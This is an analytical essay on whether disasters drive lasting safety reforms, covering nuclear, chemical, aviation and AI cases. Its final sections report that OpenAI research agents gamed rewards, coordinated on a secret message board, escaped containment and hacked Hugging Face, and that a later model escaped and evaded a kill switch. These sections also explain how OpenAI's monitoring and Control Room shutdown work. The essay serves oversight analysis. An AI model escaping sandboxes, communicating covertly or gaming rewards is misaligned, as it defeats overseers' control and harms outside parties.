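INPO is the clearest example here of an accident causing a reform. No well-known campaign for an industry inspectorate existed before March 1979, and the executives who created INPO had previously seen no need for one. Its design was partly borrowed, though. INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral and the first captain of the submarine Nautilus, and he brought in methods and people from the nuclear navy. The utilities also expected much stricter government control and may have set up INPO partly to prevent it. If so, the accident still caused the reform, but partly by making the utilities fear regulation.

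Peer pressure was not always enough. Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO criticised for years with little result. INPO's criticism helped to force out the company's top managers only after the government regulator shut the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. The industry did improve, with the risk of an unplanned shutdown falling by about half. But in 2002, after INPO had been visiting Davis-Besse for two decades, inspectors there found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid until only a thin steel lining remained.

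### Germany's phase-out

Germany twice decided to abandon nuclear power. The Greens had campaigned for a phase-out since their founding in 1980, and the Social Democrats adopted it as policy in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl. When the two parties governed together, they negotiated its terms with the utilities and made it law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could produce, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s.

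Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and liberals thought this was too soon. In autumn 2010 it gave the reactors an average of 12 more years, so that the last would have closed in the mid-2030s. Then came the Fukushima accident in Japan on 11 March 2011. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension, and the oldest reactors soon shut down. On 30 June the German parliament voted by a large majority to close all the rest by the end of 2022. (The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis.)

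Fukushima brought forward the end of nuclear power in Germany by more than a decade compared with the policy in force in February 2011. That is the right comparison for judging the accident's effect, although the new closing date was about the same as under the 2002 law. The accident triggered a return to a plan that came from Merkel's opponents and had still been law a few months earlier.

Fukushima was probably not just a pretext for Merkel's decision to close reactors, because her government had extended their lives in 2010. She said the accident had changed her view of the risk because it had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. One reason to suspect a pretext is that an important state election in Baden-Württemberg was due two weeks after her announcement, and voters there disliked the extension. Her party lost the election, and the Greens took over the state government.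 But if electoral fear moved her, the accident still played a part, because it had made voters more afraid.

The phase-out was a poor match for the causes of the accident. The disaster began with an earthquake and a tsunami that overwhelmed the plant's defences, and no German reactor faces waves like that. Other countries drew different conclusions. Britain kept planning new reactors, and American regulators ordered extra emergency equipment for existing ones. Each government's response depended heavily on what its politicians had already been arguing about, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

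The phase-out removed the hazard rather than trying to change anyone's safety culture. Perrow recommended this approach for systems that even good management cannot make safe. Critics reply that replacing reactors with coal, even for a few years, kills people through air pollution.

### Flixborough and the 1974 Act

On 1 June 1974, a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire exploded, killing 28 people. Workers had removed a leaking reactor vessel and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe gave way, and a huge cloud of flammable vapour escaped and ignited. The Health and Safety at Work Act became law two months later, on 31 July. Some short histories of British safety law connect the Act to the explosion, though the timing alone does not prove that one led to the other.

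The explosion cannot have prompted the act, because Parliament was already debating the bill before it happened. Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, had appointed a committee under Lord Robens in 1970 to review the law. (Robens was an odd choice because he had chaired the National Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips slid onto a school at Aberfan and killed 144 people.) The committee reported in July 1972 that Britain had too many detailed safety rules and too many inspectorates, and proposed a single act with general duties. The Conservative government introduced a bill based on the report in January 1974, but it lapsed when an election was called. The new Labour government introduced its own version, which the House of Commons debated at length in April.

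Flixborough was therefore at most a pretext, though nobody need have used it cynically. Without the explosion, the bill might have moved a little more slowly and lapsed a second time, because the government had no majority and called another election that autumn. But both main parties had now introduced such a bill, so whoever won would probably have tried again within a year.

Flixborough itself led to narrower changes. Later in 1974, the government set up an expert committee on major hazards, whose work contributed to rules for sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Factory inspectors had been worried about such sites since the 1960s, so here too the accident was a trigger. Engineers also learned from the accident that they must check any modification to a plant as carefully as the original design. That lesson addresses the temporary pipe directly, whereas the Act's general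 duties would have covered almost any accident at work.

The Act is still the basis of British safety law more than 50 years later. It has lasted as long as any of these reforms, although it probably owed the least to its accident.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed thousands of people, and estimates of the eventual death toll exceed 15,000. The chemical industry's best-known response was Responsible Care, a programme in which companies promise to improve their safety, health and environmental performance. Canada's trade association launched it in 1985, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988.

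The Canadian association already had a statement of principles by 1983, but companies could choose whether to sign it. After Bhopal, the association made signing a condition of membership, which suggests the accident was a fairly strong trigger for reform. Against this, the industry had other reasons to worry about its reputation. In 1979 a train carrying chlorine had derailed in Mississauga, near Toronto, and more than 200,000 people had to leave their homes. In the United States, where adoption took four years, the industry's association also faced new laws and very low public trust.

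*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether Responsible Care achieved anything. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, largely because of Bhopal, and which requires American plants to report the toxic chemicals they release. King and Lenox weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. They then compared how quickly members and non-members of Responsible Care improved on this measure from 1987 to 1996.

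The whole industry became cleaner, but members improved no faster than non-members and, on some estimates, more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members. This makes the result look worse, because a company with a bad record usually has cheaper ways to improve it, and regression to the mean should also have helped members a little.

King and Lenox suspected opportunism. A company could join, enjoy the better reputation and do nothing more, because the association neither checked members' claims independently nor expelled anyone for breaking them. Meyer and Rowan's theory of ceremonial reform predicts exactly this. INPO makes a useful comparison, since it also began as an industry policing itself after a disaster. But INPO sent inspectors, and a utility that ignored them had to worry about its insurers and the government regulator. (The American chemical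 association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, after the period that King and Lenox studied.)

King and Lenox's result may be a poor guide to whether the response to Bhopal worked, because they measured routine pollution and Bhopal was an accident. A company could spend money on stronger tanks and better alarms without reducing its ordinary emissions. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that joining Responsible Care cut a plant's likelihood of having an accident by roughly two-thirds. In a companion study, they found that members' pollution got worse relative to that of similar plants, which agrees with King and Lenox.

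Neither result is conclusive, because companies chose whether to join the programme and researchers can only partly correct for that. But together they suggest that the programme did more to reduce the kind of harm that prompted it than the kind that was easiest to measure.

### The cases compared

Only one of the seven accidents seems to have produced both the idea for the reform and the will to adopt it. In most of the others, someone had been proposing the reform for years, but the people in charge had ignored or rejected it until the accident. How each accident is labelled is a matter of judgement.

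| Reform | First proposed | Accident | Adopted | Role of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident reporting (US) | 1966, with a failed FAA scheme in the late 1960s | TWA 514, December 1974 | 1975–76 | Trigger |
| Crew resource management | NASA research in the 1970s | Tenerife, March 1977; Portland, December 1978 | 1981 at United; required by the FAA from 1998 | Weak trigger |
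| ADS-B In on aircraft in crowded airspace (US) | 2008; collision avoidance in general, 1969 | Washington, January 2025 | Agreed in principle, November 2026; not law by early December | Trigger, if it passes |
| INPO | No well-known proposal before the accident; naval model | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | End of 1979 | Cause |
| German nuclear phase-out | 1980s; law in 2002, postponed in 2010 | Fukushima, March 2011 | Mid-2011 | Trigger |
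| Health and Safety at Work Act (UK) | Robens report, July 1972 | Flixborough, June 1974 | July 1974 | Pretext at most |
| Responsible Care | Canada, by 1983 | Bhopal, December 1984 | Canada 1985, US 1988 | Trigger |

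## How many recommendations and rules last

The seven reforms above are famous, but most recommendations from investigators are much smaller, such as a change to a maintenance manual, and few people outside the industry learn whether they were carried out. In the United States, the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) publish what happened to their recommendations. Neither can order anyone to act, but regulators can, and their published rules show which requirements later governments weakened or withdrew.

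### The NTSB's 82%

The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed.

Board members vote to close each recommendation. They count the result as acceptable if the recipient did what they asked, did something else that served the same purpose, or did more. They count it as unacceptable if the recipient refused and further argument looks pointless, or never replied. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, which is a 90% success rate. (Its web page *Safety Recommendations* gives 67 and nine for the same year. Both sources describe the same way of counting, so the difference is puzzling.)

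The 82% excludes unresolved disputes. If an agency disagrees with a recommendation and the NTSB still hopes to persuade it, the recommendation stays open, with the response marked unacceptable. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard had this status. Sixty were to the FAA, four times as many as the NTSB closed with the FAA all year. An agency can therefore resist a proposal for decades without lowering the percentage. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* looked at 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that nearly a quarter had either ended in refusal or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

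The percentage also changed little from 1988 to 2008, staying between 80.5% and 82.5%, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). These figures appear to be cumulative. With 13,000 cases already closed, even a year in which every recipient refused would lower the percentage by less than one point. Figures for recent years alone would better show whether agencies still accept recommendations.

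A bigger problem is that "acceptable" usually means the recipient's response "indicates action on the safety recommendation has been completed", according to the NTSB's *Status Definitions*, an archived list from 2008. According to the same page, the NTSB does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations.

In September 2022, part of a seaplane's tail control system came apart over Mutiny Bay, Washington, because a small lock ring was missing, and all ten people aboard died in the crash. In April 2026 the NTSB closed three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company had changed its manual to require a new lock ring after every repair, clarified the assembly instructions, and sent operators a message about unapproved seals. These seem like good changes, and replacing a ring every time is simpler than judging whether it is worn. But all three are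 documents, and someone would have to inspect seaplanes to find out whether mechanics at small companies fit the new ring.

The London Fire Brigade could have passed a similar test after the Lakanal House fire because it had rewritten its policy, even though it hadn't properly trained staff to apply it.

The NTSB's record of recommendations also leaves out some improvements. In 2025 the agency counted 356 "safety actions", which are changes that follow an investigation without a formal recommendation. For example, a 2023 fire aboard a cargo ship at Port Newark killed two firefighters. The fire began in a car that workers were using to push broken-down vehicles aboard, and the port authority has since banned using passenger cars for this.

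How long adoption takes depends on what the NTSB asks for. In March 2025 it asked for urgent changes to helicopter routes near Washington's Reagan airport, and the transport secretary acted at once. The NTSB issued 50 more recommendations in January 2026, when it finished investigating the collision near the airport. Six months later its chair said that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). The NTSB says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years, so six months is still early.

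### The Chemical Safety Board

The CSB had made 1,035 recommendations by May 2026, of which 116 were still open, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026). Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump administration tries to slash funding for chemical disaster oversight* reports an earlier count of 1,019 recommendations, of which 843 had been adopted and 128 were open.

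That is 83% of all the CSB's recommendations at the time. The NTSB's 82% covers only closed recommendations, and on that basis the CSB's figure would be about 95%. Chemical companies may be more willing than the FAA to act on recommendations, or the CSB may prefer to keep waiting rather than record a refusal. In at least one case it waited years. In March 2026 it closed a recommendation to California's governor and legislature that came from a 2012 refinery fire, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026).

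CSB members also vote to close recommendations once they think the recipient has finished the work. They closed three in March 2026 and three in May. At a rate of three every two months, closing the remaining 116 would take more than six years, even if the CSB made no new ones.

The CSB may not have six years. Only two of its five board seats were filled in November 2025, according to EPA OIG (2026), the inspector general that audits it. Both members must agree on anything that needs a vote. If one left, the other could approve a budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations, according to AIHA (2026), an association of occupational health specialists.

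President Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed closing the CSB. The official reason included a plan "to redefine the proper role of the Federal Government", according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that runs Responsible Care in the United States, lobbied to keep the CSB, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. A House committee backed a 43% cut, but Congress kept the CSB funded, as JD Supra's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* reports. The next budget request proposed closing it again. The CSB was still operating in June 2026, according to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*.

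By contrast, the White House asked for $145 million for the NTSB in 2026, the same as the year before, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). If Congress ever closes the CSB, companies could still act on its open recommendations, but nobody would have the job of following up with them.

### The West, Texas rule

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. That August, President Obama issued an executive order telling federal agencies to improve safety at chemical sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then began to tighten the rules of its existing Risk Management Program, which requires sites holding large amounts of certain chemicals to prevent accidents and plan for them.

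| Date | What the EPA did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Required outside audits after accidents, studies of safer technology in some industries, and more disclosure to the public | The new administration paused key provisions, and most never took effect |
| December 2019 | Repealed or weakened many of the 2017 requirements | Remained in place until 2024 |
| March 2024 | Restored many of the 2017 requirements and added others | Set May 2027 as the main deadline for compliance |
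| March 2025 | Announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule | Led to the 2026 proposal |
| February 2026 | Proposed changes in 14 areas of the rules, removing several major requirements | Final rule still pending in August 2026 |

More than 13 years after the explosion, most sites have never had to comply with the main requirements that followed it. The rule has changed with each change of party in the White House. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) adds that every version has led to lawsuits, most of which are dormant. As of August 2026, the final version of the latest proposal was due later that year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations* (2026).

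EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) aims partly to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current rule reduces accidents. But the main requirements have hardly been in force, so there has been little chance to collect such data. The EPA argues more convincingly that some of the requirements duplicate the workplace safety regulator's. It expects companies to save roughly $240 million a year. SEJ's *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy* reports that the CSB's two remaining members publicly called the proposal "a significant step backwards".

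Chemical releases that hurt or killed people have risen by nearly 50% in recent years, according to SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026). The rise isn't evidence that the 2024 rule failed or that the 2026 proposal did harm, because the rule's main deadline hadn't arrived and the proposal hadn't taken effect.

The rule never closely matched the accident. The depot was in the EPA's programme only because it also stored ammonia. The CSB had recommended adding ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded, to the programme's list, but neither the 2017 rule nor the 2024 rule did so. Opponents also pointed out that federal investigators had concluded in 2016 that someone set the fire deliberately. That finding is a reason to improve security, but it doesn't explain why a wooden building full of ammonium nitrate stood so close to a school and a nursing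 home.

The explosion seems to have triggered reform that environmental and labour groups already wanted. In 2012, the year before, they had petitioned the EPA to require safer technology. Better coordination between chemical sites and local emergency services was one part of the reform that survived the 2019 rollback, though in a weaker form. It may also have been the part most relevant to West, since most of the dead were responders.

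The 2026 proposal would also change a requirement about "declined recommendations documentation" (EPA, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026), which means records of safety recommendations that a company has considered and turned down. If companies stop keeping these records, investigators of later accidents will find it harder to learn who knew about a hazard.

### What American reactors kept after Fukushima

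The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved faster after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and its staff task force reported within four months. In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to acquire portable pumps and generators that could keep a reactor cool if the normal power supply failed, and to install better instruments in the pools that hold spent fuel. Reactors similar in design to Fukushima's also had to have stronger vents. Separately, the NRC told every plant to recalculate the worst earthquake and flood it might face.

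The staff's December 2016 draft of a permanent rule would have required plants to show that their emergency measures could cope with the recalculated earthquakes and floods. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove this requirement. They also removed a requirement for drills. The final rule required plants to protect the equipment only against the hazards assumed in their existing designs. At many sites the new flood estimates were higher than the old ones, so the final rule required less protection there than the draft would have.

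The commissioners kept the equipment that would have helped at Fukushima but dropped the requirement to check that it would survive a similar disaster. The majority argued that the NRC was already dealing with the new hazard estimates plant by plant, and that a general requirement didn't meet the legal test for imposing new costs on existing reactors. Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, objected that plants would have to prepare only for outdated hazards. His objection is hard to dismiss, because Fukushima lost power to a tsunami much higher than its owners had planned for.

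By 2019, however, most plants had assessed their emergency measures against the new estimates. Practice may therefore have been better than the written rule, the reverse of the ceremonial reform that Meyer and Rowan described. But plants can stop voluntary safety work when money is short.

The outcome fits the earlier suggestion that equipment outlasts procedures. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC had already made plants prepare portable equipment for large fires and explosions. Fukushima led the NRC to extend that requirement to natural disasters.

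### Which disasters change policy

West and Fukushima are only two cases. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea of focusing events, compared what happened after terrorist attacks, air crashes, earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States. He looked for signs that people had discussed what went wrong and that the new policy was connected to it, because a new law alone didn't prove that anybody had learned something.

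The September 2001 attacks had the clearest effect. Within ten weeks Congress created a federal agency to screen air passengers. Many of the ideas were older. Official commissions had criticised airport security after the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 and again after a TWA jet exploded near New York in 1996. The TWA explosion helped to put terrorism on the agenda, although it turned out to have been an accident in a fuel tank.

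Seismologists and engineers had long wanted stronger buildings, so after an earthquake there were people in Washington with proposals ready. For many years no comparable group worked on hurricanes, and Congress mostly responded to them with relief money. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had more effect than most, exposing poor construction in Florida and weaknesses in the federal emergency agency. But terrorism took priority after 2001, and much of the attention to natural disasters had faded by the time Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

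Birkland's cases support Kingdon's view that a disaster mostly helps people who already have a plan. They are weaker evidence about what makes a reform last, because the book mainly covers what governments decided. A law that Congress passes on airport screening, for example, may not make passengers any safer.

In a 2009 article, Birkland also doubted many official "lessons learned" reports. He borrowed Lee Clarke's term "fantasy documents" for reports that organisations write to show that they have learned, often before anyone could know whether they have.

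### Why lessons get lost

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and former safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, thought that most accidents repeat earlier ones. He began his book *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) by arguing that accidents happen because people don't use the knowledge they have, not because they lack it. He blamed this largely on staff turnover: "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." For example, an engineer might add a second valve after a fire, and fifteen years later her successor might see that nobody uses it and remove it to save on maintenance.

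ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by a European association of safety specialists, quotes Kletz's remark but disagrees in part, arguing that organisations can also store what they have learned in equipment, design rules, procedures and databases. The American submarine programme supports this, since it has outlasted everyone who founded it. But once people forget the reason for a rule, it is easy to drop in the next round of cuts.

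The ESReDA guide divides learning into five steps: somebody reports the event, somebody analyses it, managers plan corrective action, they carry it out, and they check whether it worked. Learning fails if any step fails. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of incidents would get through all five. (The 80% is only an illustration.)

Each step has its own obstacles. Staff may not report an event if they fear punishment. Investigators may stop at the direct cause. Managers may agree to a plan but never follow it up or check whether it worked. Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason not to record what they find. The last step gets the least attention, even in good public records. When the NTSB marks a recommendation as acceptable, it records that the fourth step was taken, usually on the word of the organisation that took it.

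Wood, Koutelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* that the chemical industry has done little more than collect information. The European Union has required operators to report major accidents since 1982, and France, Germany and Japan have built their own databases. But the databases use different categories and languages, so they are hard to search together. Many entries also give only a technical cause, so an engineer who reads that a pump seal failed can't tell whether the company had cut its maintenance budget.

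Wood and colleagues list four major accidents between 2013 and 2020 in which they think companies failed to apply published lessons. At West, the danger of contaminated ammonium nitrate was already well known. At a BASF site in Ludwigshafen, Germany, in 2016, the lessons concerned work that produces heat or sparks, and the supervision of contractors. These examples show that publishing a lesson isn't enough, but not how often lessons fail, because nobody records the accidents that lessons prevented.

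Wood and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to a management style that relies on orders and compliance, which discourages questions. They want senior executives to lead learning themselves and make it safe to speak up. This is plausible, but their main evidence that a different management style improves safety is a study led by one of them.

Kletz suggested that companies write the reason for each rule next to it, with an account of the accident that led to it, and keep a book of old accident reports in every control room. The engineer who wanted to remove the second valve would then at least have learned about the fire. There is little evidence on how well this works, but it costs companies almost nothing to try.

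## What AI developers changed after safety incidents

The NTSB and the CSB can report how many of their recommendations were carried out. For AI, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, made a rougher count of the responses to 1,060 incidents. They used every complete entry submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. They looked for ten kinds of response, grouped under four goals, and an incident could have more than one kind.

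| Goal | Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Acknowledgment | Perpetrators' communication | 541 | 51.0% |
| Attribution | Investigation of harm | 357 | 33.7% |
| Attribution | Initiation of lawsuits | 176 | 16.6% |
| Remedy | Repercussions, such as fines or dismissals | 114 | 10.8% |
| Remedy | Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Reform | AI design changes | 112 | 10.6% |
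| Reform | Content or product removal | 121 | 11.4% |
| Reform | Discontinuation | 47 | 4.4% |
| Reform | Law or policy change | 79 | 7.5% |

Those responsible made a public statement after about half the incidents, and a design change followed about one in ten. AI companies helped change a law or policy, including their own internal policies, in 29 cases, just under 3%.

Xiao and colleagues report that 28% of incidents led to some kind of reform. That figure must include content takedowns and product recalls, which they describe elsewhere as a remedy, because without them it would be at most about 22%, even if no incident led to two kinds of reform.

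The small numbers are also unreliable, because a language model did most of the sorting. It agreed with human coders 87% of the time. If it wrongly found a law or policy change in 5% of the incidents that had none, about 50 of the 79 would be mistakes. On the other hand, the repository relies mainly on news reports, so it misses anything a company changed without telling anyone.

Most of these incidents were also very different from a reactor accident. In one, an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer. A company has much more reason to change when it loses control of its own system, as several have done since July 2026.

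### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Astra was an upcoming model that, according to OpenAI, was not involved in the breach. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on which dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards.

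| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then restored them case by case |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release, wider monitoring, and a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework |
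| 26 August | Published its incident report and promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another escape |
| Late September | Shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Published guidelines for safety cases |
| 29 October | Described its expanded monitoring |
| 9 November | Announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs |
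| Mid-November | Named four outside evaluators |
| 18 November | Published an account of its safeguards at every stage |

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. It comes from OpenAI's posts, which the company's *Safety* news page lists by date, or from journalists' summaries of them.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used by the runs it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls that "a fifth of the machine", but this is an overstatement because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns. Reforms made purely for show, of the kind Meyer and Rowan described,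 usually require little sacrifice, whereas OpenAI's changes delayed its research, if its account is right.

### Whether the breach was the reason

On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported. But in a post that day, it gave two reasons for urgency: the breach and Astra's hacking ability. The changes have different histories and are best considered separately.

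The breach plainly caused the emergency pause in late July, but the Astra pause is less clearly linked to it. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in the framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach this level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

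OpenAI already had a rule for this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, required safeguards during development for any model that reached Critical, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI had therefore committed itself to something like the Astra pause 15 months before the breach. It announced the pause 18 days after tracing the attack, and without the attack it would probably have had to do much the same that month. (Staff who had just watched their agents break into another company may also have been less willing to give Astra the benefit of the doubt.)

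The wider monitoring was more a response to the breach. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its requirement for Astra is stricter. The model that did most of the damage in July was about the size of Sol. If OpenAI had been worried only about Astra, it could have limited the new monitoring to Astra.

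Before July, OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests from which the agents escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. The breach prompted OpenAI to close this gap in its monitoring, though nobody can say how long the gap would otherwise have lasted.

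Some critics think OpenAI had broken its own rule before the breach. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the watchdog group Midas Project argue that the July model looked Critical on a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. If the critics are right, the safeguards were already due, and OpenAI applied its rule to Astra only after a public embarrassment. Their argument depends partly on whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target, which is debatable.

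So the August statement is partly true, but OpenAI also had a motive to make it, because a company that expects lawsuits would rather describe its safeguards as planned than as repairs. By 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described them as a response to the incident "and, separately," to Astra, which fits the evidence better. The earlier statement reverses the usual pretext, in which leaders exaggerate how much an accident had to do with their plans.

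OpenAI's rewrite of its safety framework is the hardest change to judge. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching its top thresholds. That is a good reason to revise it, but a company also has the most to gain from looser rules when its models reach those thresholds. Whether the new rules are looser or stricter therefore matters more than the fact that OpenAI is rewriting them. Three months later OpenAI was still rating new models as High or Critical, though a revised framework could keep those labels.

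The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks under the framework. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). NASA's safety office formally continued to exist while its staff shrank, so it would help to know how many people at OpenAI do this work and whom they report to.

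### Whether the changes fit the causes

After its investigation, OpenAI blamed four habits of its agents: cheating to earn rewards, continuing with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. It also blamed missing monitors, previously unknown security flaws, and its own slow response to early warnings.

Most of the technical changes match these findings closely. For example, OpenAI is training models to recognise a broken or impossible task and stop. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the secret message board they used to coordinate, so an agent that had learned to give up on such tasks would have had little reason to use the board.

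OpenAI's response to early warnings was weaker. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July didn't know what those observations meant. Turner would have called these weeks an incubation period.

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run. These won't help much if the old rules were already clear and people were too busy to use them, but it's hard to know whether that was the case.

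On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with external advisors, which its Safety and Security Committee would oversee. It later brought in METR and Redwood Research, independent research groups that study AI risks. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which include the attack but not the warnings in May. James Baker's panel at BP had a similarly narrow remit.

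### The escape of 20 September

Two months after the breach, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

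Containment failed even though OpenAI had announced stronger barriers between its models and the internet in August, but the new monitoring worked much better. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the spring incident, agents had reached the internet by 26 May, but the security alert that exposed them came on 19 July, 54 days later.

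This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI changed its behaviour as well as its documents, but the timings are OpenAI's own and cover a single event. OpenAI seems to have been less successful at stopping the model than at spotting it. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also includes the words "its kill switch failed".

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitors, with more flattering results. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This replay is much weaker evidence than the September escape, which nobody had seen in advance, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the July incident to make the monitors better at catching exactly this behaviour.

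OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November, appears to be its response to the failed kill switch. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. If somebody has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room itself fails, the models are blocked too. This safeguard already applied to the most advanced research in early November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

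The September escape was probably a trigger for Control Room, but OpenAI had already said on 26 August that it wanted fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. The idea therefore came after the first incident and before the second. It is also unclear whether anyone could build such a system from scratch in the seven weeks between the escape and the announcement.

Control Room is more likely to last than a manual because it works even if people forget what happened in July. But it still depends on people to keep every job connected to it and to refuse exceptions when a deadline is near. The Insider reports that OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside the system, which suggests that the company has considered this problem.

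OpenAI also went further on internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models with no live internet access. Removing the connection is simpler than supervising it, and closer to what Perrow would have recommended.

### Safety cases and a shelved release

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September call for a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that an operation is acceptably safe) before a major reinforcement-learning run. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto the run, and training managers should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

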